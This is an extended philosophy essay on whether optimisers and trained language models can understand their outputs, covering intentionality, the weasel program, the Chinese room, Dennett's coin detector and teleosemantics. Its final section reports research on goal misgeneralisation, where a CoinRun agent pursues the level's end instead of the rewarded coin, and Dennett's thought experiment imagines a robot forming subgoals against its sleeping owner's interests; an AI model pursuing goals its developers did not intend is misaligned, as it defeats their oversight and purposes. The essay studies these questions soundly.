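# Can a machine understand its outputs if only human-set criteria judge them?

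## What is the question, and what does an optimiser do?

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can understand what it produces. The question has become more pressing with the spread of optimisers, processes that generate or adjust candidates to raise a score. An engineer who needs a light, stiff bracket can have a program vary thousands of shapes and keep those that score best on a formula for weight and stiffness. The engineer chose the formula, and the program needs no information that the shapes are brackets or that anybody wants one. Engineers now use much larger optimisers to build systems that write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, which people ordinarily take as evidence of thought. The question is whether such a system understands any of its outputs if only a score that people chose has ever sorted the good ones from the bad.

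### Intentionality, understanding and agency

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the name "Fido" is about a dog. The modern discussion goes back to Franz Brentano, who proposed in 1874 that all mental states have this property and that nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains why the property is puzzling. Ordinary physical relations hold only between things that exist, so Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both exist. But a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, and anyone can think about dinosaurs or numbers.

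Intentionality, the property of being about something, is easy to confuse with intention. An intention to buy milk is a kind of mental state that leads to action. It has intentionality because it is about buying milk, but so do the belief that the milk is sour and the fear that the shop has shut, and neither of those is a plan to do anything. Whether a machine acts on purpose is therefore a different question from whether any state inside it is about anything. Philosophers also distinguish the original intentionality that a thought seems to have on its own from the derived intentionality of a printed word such as "rain", which is about rain only because people use it that way.

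Understanding requires more than a true belief. Someone can know that it is raining by looking out of the window and have no idea why. To understand why the coffee spilled, a person has to connect the spill with the knee that knocked the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many philosophers think understanding means grasping such connections, and several tie this grasp to abilities. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and foresee how changing one part will affect the others. In what follows, "understanding why" means grasping the reasons something is so, and a person shows it by explaining the thing, drawing consequences from it and coping with changed cases. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since many people feel that they know how the pedals drive a bicycle but get it wrong when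 they try to explain.

In the most general sense, an agent is a being that can act. On the standard conception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, to act is to do something on purpose, usually for a reason, or to do something else by doing that. A man who switches on the light and so alerts a burglar he didn't know about has performed both actions, because he meant to do the first. One less demanding account counts bacteria as minimal agents because they keep themselves alive by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings, even though they have no mental picture of any goal. The accounts differ on whether an agent's goals must be its own, which matters for machines.

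### A search for one phrase

The biologist Richard Dawkins described a very small optimiser in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Its task was to produce a line from Hamlet, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and each can be any of 27 symbols, the capital letters and the space. A monkey typing 28 of these symbols at random would produce the line with probability (1/27)^28, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40.

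Dawkins's program started from a random string of 28 characters. It made many copies of the string, with occasional random errors, compared each copy with the target, and kept the closest one as the parent of the next batch. In three runs the program reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Elsberry notes in *The “Weasel” Saga* that Dawkins did not publish the number of copies or the error rate. Elsberry's own version made 250 copies per generation and gave each character a 1 in 27 chance of being redrawn at random. It scored each copy by counting the characters that matched the target in the right place. In the run he printed, the best copy had 1 character right after the first generation, 13 after the eleventh, 20 after the eighteenth and all 28 after the forty-first, by which time the program had scored 10,250 strings.

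Elsberry also worked out what copying does to a string when no selection follows. Let *L* be the length of the target, *K* the number of symbols, *μ* the chance that a character changes, and *C* the number of characters already right. The expected change in *C* from one act of copying is

*μ*(*L* − *C*)/*K* − *μC*(*K* − 1)/*K*

The left-hand term counts wrong characters that become right by chance, and the right-hand term counts right ones that become wrong. The expression simplifies to *μ*(*L*/*K* − *C*), and *L*/*K* here is about 1.04. So once a parent has two characters right, its average copy is worse than the parent. With 27 right, the average copy loses nearly one of them. Copying alone would degrade the phrase, so all the progress comes from ranking. More than a third of the copies of a 27-character match keep every correct character. In roughly one generation in eight, at least one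 of the 250 copies does so and also gains the missing letter, and the program keeps that copy.

The program ranks strings only by how many characters match the target. In generation 30 of Elsberry's run, the best string was WETHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEWSVL, and in generation 31 it was JETHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEWSVL. The start of the second string makes less sense to an English reader, but the program scored the two equally because each had 25 characters right.

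The meaning of the target phrase plays no part in how the search finds it, so a meaningless target would make no difference. We can replace the line from Hamlet with any 28 characters of gibberish and, at each position, swap the names of the old target's symbol and the new target's symbol. The starting strings and the errors are just as random after the swap, and every match with the old target becomes a match with the new one. Each run towards the line from Hamlet therefore corresponds to an equally likely run towards the gibberish, with the same scores and the same number of generations.

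Programs of this kind are called genetic algorithms, and engineers use them on design problems. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, makes the general point that the part that copies and selects strings works without any information about what they stand for. Interpreting them is left entirely to the fitness function, the formula that scores them, which comes from outside. The phrase search is an extreme case, though. *War of the Weasels* notes that genetic algorithms built for research or industry do not start with an exact description of the answer, and that Dawkins gave his program one only to teach the power of cumulative selection. He warned readers that natural selection has no distant target.

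When the answer isn't known in advance, writing the scoring formula becomes the hard part. Toffoli imagines an engineer who wants to evolve a camera. If the formula rewards only a working camera, the search gets no sign of progress, since a lens without a shutter scores as badly as a heap of scrap. A formula that rewards intermediate steps has to encode what a camera looks like and how somebody might build one, which is much of the knowledge the engineer hoped to do without. The search might also produce an object that resembles a camera but takes no pictures. Much of the cleverness in a successful design may therefore come from whoever wrote the formula.

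### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training is a search for better weights. The training software calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score and makes that change, whereas the phrase search tries out random copies. Developers commonly use several kinds of score, one after another.

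Training starts with predicting the next word in existing text. For each word, the software calculates a penalty, or loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text is "the kettle began to boil", the loss on "boil" is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. The right answer is whatever the writer wrote, so the software scores predictions the same way for false sentences as for true ones.

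Next, people read two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices, and it gives every reply a number *r*. In a common version, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so if A scores one point higher than B, about 73 per cent of raters would choose A. The developers then adjust the language model until its replies earn high numbers. The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value. It predicts what raters would choose, and what they choose under time pressure is itself only a guide to which reply is better.

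For some tasks, a program can grade the model's output. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or check that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by permitted rules. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An answer that only sounds right is unlikely to pass such checks, but a proof checker gives the same pass to a valid proof of a trivial statement as to a valid proof of a deep one.

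All these scores are used during training. After release, developers normally leave the weights unchanged, and ordinary use involves no loss or reward. Suppose a user gives the model four titles for an essay and asks for the best. The model uses its weights to turn the request into an answer, without running a formula for good titles. Any comparison happens inside the model, in a form that training shaped and nobody wrote down. Other systems do use an outside scorer while they run. A program that searches for new algorithms, for example, may produce thousands of candidates and test each one, much as the phrase program did.

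"The system" can refer to the training process, which is an optimiser in the strict sense, or to the trained model, which the optimiser produced. The phrase search produces a string of 28 characters, which does not judge anything, whereas language-model training produces a mechanism that takes in text and responds differently to different texts.

### The argument

The case against machine understanding, in the form that starts from the score, goes like this:

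1. The system ranks its outputs only by a score that people set.
2. Ranking outputs by a score is not the same as grasping an idea, that is, registering what the idea means and why it is good.
3. Understanding an idea requires that grasp.
4. So the system does not understand its outputs.
5. Its agency is therefore at most borrowed from the people who set the score.

The phrase program is good evidence for step 2. If the same ranking works equally well on gibberish, then ranking as such cannot amount to grasping a meaning. But step 4 follows only if the system does nothing besides ranking, and the argument relies on the word "only" in step 1 to establish that. It is true of the phrase program, as anyone can confirm by reading its few dozen lines of code. For a trained language model, step 1 describes how the weights were produced but leaves open what they now do. A chess coach might reward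 a pupil only for wins. The reward doesn't explain why attacking two pieces at once is useful, but the pupil may well work that out. A defender of the argument will reply that the pupil already had a mind when the lessons began and the machine did not. The reply has some force, but it shifts the dispute from the score to what training can build.

Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on the score's human origin. If counting matches falls short of understanding a sentence, it does so whoever chose the sentence, or if nobody did. Human origin does matter to step 5, and to the separate worry that a machine's states are about things only in the way printed words are. Step 5 also needs the premise that real agency requires understanding, or at least goals that belong to the agent. Those who count bacteria as agents reject the requirement of understanding, but they still deny agency to artificial systems,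 arguing that machines do not maintain themselves through a metabolism.

### Origin, possession and adequacy

A criterion is a standard used to rank outputs, such as a fitness function, a loss, a reward or a proof checker. The objection that a machine has only human-set criteria conflates three questions: who set the criterion (origin), whether the system itself represents and applies it (possession), and whether it tracks what makes an output good or only a stand-in for that (adequacy).

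The answers do not always go together in ordinary life. A dog-show judge applies a breed standard that a kennel club wrote before she was born, yet she has memorised it, uses it on dogs she has never seen and can defend her marks. A diner who picks restaurants by the length of the queue faithfully follows a rule he made himself, and sometimes eats badly. A sieve sorts gravel by size without error but holds no standard.

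Dawkins chose the criterion in the phrase program, which perfectly tests whether a string is that line from Hamlet but cannot test whether a string makes sense. It is less clear whether the program itself has a standard. The code stores the target and compares each copy with it, but whether that counts as representing a standard depends on how strictly one defines representation. A trained language model is a less certain case. People chose the loss and the rewards, but those formulas are not part of the model that a user talks to. If the model has some way of telling better from worse, it acquired it in training, and nobody can work out what it is from the formulas. Its adequacy would have to be tested case by case. Knowing who set the score therefore does not settle whether the system has a standard, or whether that standard is any good.

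## Is a machine's meaning borrowed because people gave it its purpose?

Many philosophers have thought that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like printed words, because people build computers for their own purposes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) counts this among the most influential arguments against the claim that computers can think. If the argument works, it applies directly to optimisers, since people choose the score that gives an optimiser its purpose. John Searle's Chinese room, the most famous attack on machine understanding, depends very little on who chose the machine's purpose, although it seems to support the argument.

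### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but readers will assume he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had general information about restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) tested this claim by imagining doing the program's work himself.

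Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that people lock him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. They then hand him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules because they mention only the shapes of the symbols. Without his knowing, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third a set of questions, the English rules the program, and the symbols he hands back his answers. With practice, and as the rules improve, he comes to give answers as good as a native speaker's.

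The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good to them, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies his wider target as functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role.

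Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some defenders suggested that the man would contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answered that the two would be very different, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because an observer could describe digestion as information processing.

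Searle's answer depends on inferring "nothing in the man understands Chinese" from "the man does not understand Chinese", which is open to doubt. A man's immune system can distinguish between viruses he has never heard of. Perhaps running an elaborate enough program in his head would produce an understanding that he couldn't report in English. But Searle is right that defenders of the reply need an independent reason to believe this. They can't cite the good answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. The thought experiment is therefore a stronger argument against treating behaviour as proof of understanding than for the claim that the whole system understands nothing.

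Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which words refer to things through causal links with them. The man in the room has never seen a hamburger alongside its Chinese symbol, but a robot could. Searle first points out that the reply gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. This answer has the same weakness as his last one, because it tests the man, who is only a component of the robot.

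In another reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing a valve for each connection between neurons, and thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, meaning whatever the biology of neurons does to produce thoughts. He compares this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. He thinks scientists would have to find out which physical processes have these powers.

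Searle holds that a computer's meaning is borrowed. He argues that people extend their own purposes to their tools, which is why they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He places any meaning a computer seems to have in the minds of its programmers and users. But the origin of the program plays no part in his Chinese room thought experiment. If the rule book had come together by accident, or if an optimiser had produced it, the man would understand exactly as much Chinese as before. Searle also thinks that a man-made machine could think if its makers reproduced a nervous system closely enough, and he allows that a different chemistry might work. On his account, such a machine would have thoughts even if people built it for their own purposes. His objection is to programs, so anyone who wants to argue from human-given purposes needs a different argument.

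### Borrowed meaning and assigned functions

The case that a machine's meaning is borrowed because people gave it its purpose starts with ordinary artefacts. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in an entry on intentionality for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, give the example of an encyclopedia, whose intentionality is entirely derived. If engineers put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might take the machine for a person, but it would still be a tool for consulting an encyclopedia. A chess computer has states that stand for positions on the board and a goal of beating its opponent, but people gave it that goal for their own amusement. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument.

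Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, had explained why the symbols in a computer seem to need help from outside. He imagines a machine that prints rows of ordinary digits and signs, such as

= 5 = 1 ÷

The row is nonsense in the usual notation, but the machine's rules deal only with shapes, so a reader can interpret the symbols differently. The machine has fifteen symbols, the ten digits and five signs, and there are over a trillion ways to shuffle their usual meanings. Under one shuffle the row means 9 ÷ 9 = 8 and the machine's other rows are equally false, while under another it means 1 + 1 = 2 and the other rows are also true. Haugeland argues that this second scheme is better than its rivals because a reader who adopts it can use knowledge of numbers to predict the machine's output. For example, if a row begins 7 4 0 1, which now means 9 − 6 =, the next symbol will be the one that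 means 3.

The symbols alone don't determine their interpretation, but people can't interpret them however they like, because nearly every interpretation produces gibberish. The machine's contact with the world narrows the choice further. Haugeland notes that if a machine adds a certain symbol to its records whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which that symbol means a flaming giraffe is probably wrong. It is still an open question whether the best interpretation captures what the machine's states mean or only a use people can make of them.

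The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a state can be mistaken only if it has a function. A doorbell normally rings because somebody is pressing the button. A ring caused by a short circuit doesn't indicate this, and we can call it a false alarm only because the bell is *supposed* to. People assigned the doorbell its function, and if they had assigned it a different one, the same ring would have meant something else. A natural function doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. For example, certain bacteria contain something that indicates magnetic north, and following it keeps them away from toxic surface water, though nobody designed it to do so. Dretske thought that assigned functions give a state only a meaning that depends on the people who assigned them, and that thoughts need natural functions. By this standard, a score that people choose for an optimiser looks very much like an assigned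 function.

### The coin detector in Panama

In 1987, Daniel Dennett argued that people made too much of the contrast between assigned and natural functions. He began with the part of an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts this device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which in effect means that a US quarter is here. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and we call that an error, even though the same laws of physics produce Q in both cases. The device is a detector of quarters, and not of quarters-or-slugs, only because its designers and owners want it to be.

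Now suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. According to Dennett and Haugeland, American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. In Panama the device responds to coins as it did before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and the US quarter is the slug. The state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the device has changed.

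Dennett asks when the meaning changes. He imagines that a counter in the device has recorded over a million coins in ten years of American service, but in his view this record doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on why the device is in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, it correctly detects the first balboa it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, accepting a balboa means nothing until somebody notices that the device is useful and puts it to work. Some cases will have no clear answer, which troubles nobody because the device is only a machine.

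Dennett then runs the same thought experiment on a person. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose that somebody has taken him, without his knowledge, to a planet with no horses, and he is looking at a schmorse, an animal that looks just like one. Either Jones wrongly thinks he sees a horse, or he rightly thinks he sees a schmorse. Many philosophers are certain that there is a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett takes this certainty to be the mark of a belief in original intentionality, and he doesn't share it. He interprets Jones by the same rules as the coin detector, and where those rules give no answer, he thinks there is none.

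### A robot to guard a sleeper

A coin detector is so simple that conclusions about it may not apply to a mind, so Dennett added an example with a far more capable machine. In this thought experiment, you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on later generations to look after you, and a fixed shelter couldn't move if somebody decided to put a road through it. So you build a giant robot, install the capsule inside it and go to sleep.

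Everything in the robot is there to keep you alive. But you can't steer it while you are unconscious, or foresee four centuries of events, so you have to let it make its own plans. It must find energy and recognise danger. Other sleepers' robots may compete with it for fuel, and it must estimate when an alliance is worth the risk. It will form subsidiary goals based on its assessment of its own situation. Some may take a century to pursue, and some may be bad for you despite your best efforts. Another robot might even persuade it to put its mission second. It will also have to monitor and report on its own internal states, and Dennett thinks these reports would be about the best evidence available of what the states mean.

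Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot merely behaves as if it planned and decided, because its whole purpose came from you. But Dennett argues that people have a similar history. He borrows Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't foresee anything or act quickly, but natural selection has produced bodies and brains whose activity tends to preserve those genes. People can ignore this original purpose and adopt others, much as the robot can. So if the robot's intentionality is derived because something else gave it its purpose, ours is derived too.

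Dennett accepts that conclusion. He sees no deep difference between a shopping list in the head and one on paper, since each gets its meaning from its role in a larger scheme of purposes. If anything counts as the original source of meaning, he thinks it is natural selection. He also accepts that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, and that when the facts about function support two interpretations equally well, no other fact decides between them.

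The argument can also be turned against the principle it relies on, that a thing's intentionality is derived if something outside it gave it its purpose. A reader who accepts that natural selection shaped the human brain, but is sure that human thoughts are not borrowed from anything, has a reason to reject that principle. Without it, the robot's having a designer no longer shows that its states are borrowed. Whether the reader accepts or rejects the principle, it cannot distinguish people from machines. To distinguish them, a critic has to find a difference between what engineers do and what natural selection does.

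### Natural selection as a designer

Searle holds that people have beliefs and artefacts such as thermostats do not, and he counts any theory that denies this as refuted. He argues that the difference must also be intrinsic to the systems, because otherwise an observer could treat hurricanes as minds and people as mindless. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he adds that beliefs bring standards with them, such as truth and consistency, and that a system consisting only of blind causes contains no standards. In his view, evolution cannot supply these standards, because Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from biology. If he is right, natural selection gave people no purposes from which they could have derived meaning.

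This is a fair complaint about describing natural selection as if it were an engineer, but it doesn't establish that only brains can have intrinsic meaning. Searle holds that brain processes cause beliefs, so he must accept that a physical organ can produce standards of truth. Until somebody explains what neurons contribute, it is hard to know whether other machinery could contribute it too.

A related objection, which Dennett raised himself, is that aboutness cannot derive from a process that has none. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and talk of what Mother Nature "had in mind" is a metaphor. A printed word can borrow its meaning from speakers because they already have meanings, but natural selection has none, so our thoughts can hardly borrow theirs from it.

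Dennett answers that selection can favour a trait for one effect and not another without representing either. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they beat rhythmically. He thinks this means there was a reason why hearts exist long before any creature could think about reasons. The borrowing of meaning has to stop somewhere, and he prefers that it stop at a process that represents nothing, because that at least explains how representation began.

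This is an attractive account of how aboutness could begin, but it does not show that human thoughts are derived in the sense that matters for printed words. A word's meaning depends on somebody's use or interpretation, and natural selection is not a user or interpreter. If selection produced the first states that were about anything, those states did not borrow their aboutness from anyone, however long their history. Dennett has stretched "derived" to cover anything whose purposes have an outside explanation. Aizawa and Adams (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, also find him unclear about what he wants to prove. They distinguish four claims in another of his essays: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of the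 four for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to combine, because if there were no distinction, it would make little sense to say that people have only the derived kind.

Nanay makes a similar point about his shirt, which is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, though nobody would call its colour derived. When people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer's states are for. Dennett therefore needs natural selection to be enough to explain what human mental states are for, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

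One reason comes from a dispute over whether selection can explain why an organism has the traits it has. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks it can't, because selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, and the survivor passes the trait on to a daughter. The daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, not because her parent's sibling died. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when it is cumulative, with changes building up over many generations.

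The phrase search illustrates Neander's reply. A copying error supplied the last missing letter, but it had a nearly finished string to complete only because the program had kept the best string in every earlier generation. Dennett also doesn't have to explain why a particular person has a mind. As Nanay grants, explaining why minds are present in the human population would be enough. Dennett therefore relies here on a disputed claim in the philosophy of biology that nobody has clearly refuted.

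Nanay's other reason concerns how a function is passed on. An engineer designs a type of corkscrew to open bottles, and every corkscrew of that type has that function. But selection acted on the hearts of a child's ancestors, not on the child's own heart. To give the child's heart their function, Dennett has to say that it belongs to the same type as theirs, and Nanay asks what makes this true. If the answer is that all these organs have the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular. The answer can't be shared shape, since fish hearts have one auricle and amphibian hearts have two, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared descent is too broad, because an eagle's wing shares its descent with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors could exclude the foreleg, but it could also exclude the ancient amphibian's eyes, which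 do belong with the eagle's. Eyes have kept the same job and forelimbs have not, so we already have to know the function to decide how far back "recent" goes.

Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not. A defender of Dennett might try to do without types and say that the function of a child's heart is whatever its forerunners did, in the latest stretch of its history, that kept hearts being copied. "Latest" is vague, and an organ halfway between two jobs may have no definite function. But this vagueness does not make the account circular, and Dennett accepted indefinite functions from the start. Philosophers who want every thought to have one definite meaning will not accept the proposal.

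The other half of Nanay's contrast fits hand-written programs better than trained systems. A programmer who writes a routine decides what it is for, but the developers of a language model choose only the score and don't know in advance what internal states will form. Their choice of score does not by itself explain what each state is for. Nanay made a similar point in 2006, when he wrote that some AI systems were acquiring impressive capacities without built-in routines, and that this made it more promising to argue that a computer's intentionality isn't derived. He also emphasises that his objection to Dennett does not show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

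### What an outside purpose leaves undecided

Dennett has not shown that human thoughts have borrowed meaning, but his robot example does reveal a gap in the case against machines. That case depends on the principle that anything given its purpose from outside has only borrowed meaning. An ordinary example gives reason to doubt this. A couple might have a child because they want help on the farm, and spend years training the child to look after cows, but their plan is not what makes the child's thoughts about cows. A critic will answer that the child has a human brain. That is a good answer, but it means that the brain matters, whatever the parents wanted. Searle would say the same of an artificial nervous system that people had built to do a job. Even Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have it when new.

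An outside purpose does settle the meaning in some cases. The meaning of the coin detector's state changed when the franchise holder gave the detector a new job, and it could change again if the plan did. The line from Hamlet that the phrase search produces is about a weasel only for people who read English. To tell whether a state's meaning is borrowed in this way, we can ask whether it would change if people's intentions and interpretations changed while the machine and its interactions with the world stayed the same.

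The sleeper's robot is harder to classify by this test. By the year 2300 its owner has been unconscious for centuries, and everybody who knew the robot's purpose may be dead. Suppose it still uses one of its internal states to find fuel, and runs short of power whenever that state is wrong. A stranger who decided that the state was about the weather would predict the robot's behavior badly, and the decision would not change where the robot looked for fuel. Searle would reply that if a program runs the robot, the state is still only a symbol that means nothing to the machine. He may be right, but his objection is to how the robot works, and it would apply equally to a robot that nobody had designed.

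## Can training against a human-set score give inner states meaning?

The sleeper's robot runs short of power when the state it uses to find fuel is wrong. Like Dretske's doorbell, the state can be wrong only if it has a function. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content also depends on its function. On most versions, that function depends on the history of selection or learning that explains why the state is there. If natural selection can give a frog's brain states meaning in this way, training might do the same for a machine's states, even though people chose the score.

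### What a frog's signal is for

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, introduces the theory with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and a monkey that hears the eagle call looks up. Papineau follows Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, in distinguishing the producer of a signal (the monkey that calls) from its consumer (the monkey that responds). Suppose a signal *R* leads the consumer to do *B*, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve *E*. Then *R* represents *C*, the condition that ensures *B* brings about *E*. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means that there is an eagle. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the part of its brain that controls movement.

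On this account, frequent false alarms don't change what the call means. Papineau supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Monkeys that call too readily do well, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. But the call helps monkeys survive only on the rare occasions when there really is an eagle, so a call set off by a cloud is an error, however common such calls are.

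The frog is a harder case. When a fly passes, a signal in the frog's brain makes it snap its tongue in that direction, but it will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. If the signal means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog is right, even though it gets no food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor challenged defenders of teleosemantics to say why the first reading is better, since we could equally well describe the frog's visual system as designed to respond to small, dark, moving things.

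Papineau answers that what matters is the condition for success, and that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. But it gains nothing from a fly either unless it swallows and digests it, so by the same reasoning the signal might mean "nutrients", or even "something that will help me reproduce". To avoid this, Papineau borrows Karen Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so it has done its job even if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, the system that aims the tongue has done its job once it catches a fly, even if the stomach then fails, so the signal means "fly".

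Neander concluded that the frog's signal means "small, dark thing". Papineau traces her conclusion to an assumption he rejects, that a healthy animal cannot misrepresent something just because its surroundings are unhelpful. They agree that function determines content but disagree about whether the frog made a mistake.

### Learning and training

Dretske thought that learning could do for an individual what natural selection does for a species. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) summarise one version of his view, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of its learning period. Suppose adults correct a child until she says "dog" only when she sees dogs. From then on, the inner state that prompts the word means "dog", and if she later mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk, she has made an error. A machine could learn in a similar way.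 If one of its states came to control its behaviour because of what that state had indicated in the machine's own past, nobody would have assigned the state its function, which is why Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality.

Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends and errors begin. He also argued that such a point would not help much, because the child would probably have called the fox a dog if it had turned up during her lessons. Her state therefore always carried information about both dogs and anything else she would have taken for one.

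The first half of this objection is weaker against trained models, because developers stop changing the weights on a definite date. But they may choose that date because the budget has run out, and it would be odd for a state's meaning to depend on that. The second half applies in full, because a model would have responded the same way to many examples that its training happened to leave out.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do, so an arrangement of weights gets its function from helping to reduce that error. Mutations are random, whereas training software changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error, but they think this doesn't matter because both processes establish a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing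 it. They seem right, since parents also correct a child in a particular direction and her words still have meaning. A more serious difficulty is that a history of training may not single out one content for a state, as happened with a small system that learned to play a video game.

### The coin at the right-hand end

In the game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place, it still handled the obstacles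 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

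Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays capable in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. To infer what an agent is pursuing, they compare how well different goals explain its path. The probability of a goal *R*, given a path *τ*, is proportional to

*p*(*τ* | *R*) × *η*(*R*)

where *η*(*R*) is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the path, and *p*(*τ* | *R*) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take it. In the training levels, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted the right-hand end would take the same path, so watching more of those levels can never tell them apart. Moving the coin can. Suppose a coin-seeker would run past the coin in one level in a hundred, and an end-seeker in half of them. A single run past the coin then multiplies the odds in favour of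 the end-seeker by 50.

This is good evidence about what the agent pursued, but it doesn't settle what its states meant. Running right needed a coin at the end to succeed. If we use that condition to interpret the state that made the agent run right, as Papineau does with the frog, the state means that there is a coin that way, and it is false when the coin has moved. If we instead interpret the state by what it responds to, it means something like "the end is that way". It is then true in the new levels too, and the agent has made no mistake, even though it didn't do what its developers wanted.

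Paul Pietroski invented a case that is closer to the coin agent than the frog is. Imaginary creatures called kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunts them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and the snorf can't follow. Red things help a kimu only by leading it away from the snorf, so Papineau's theory implies that the state they cause in it means "no predators here". Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red". Papineau replies that this seems obvious only if we imagine that kimu have general-purpose vision, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If their sensitivity to red has only one use, "no predators" is a reasonable reading. By the same reasoning, an agent that can only play CoinRun has a state about coins.

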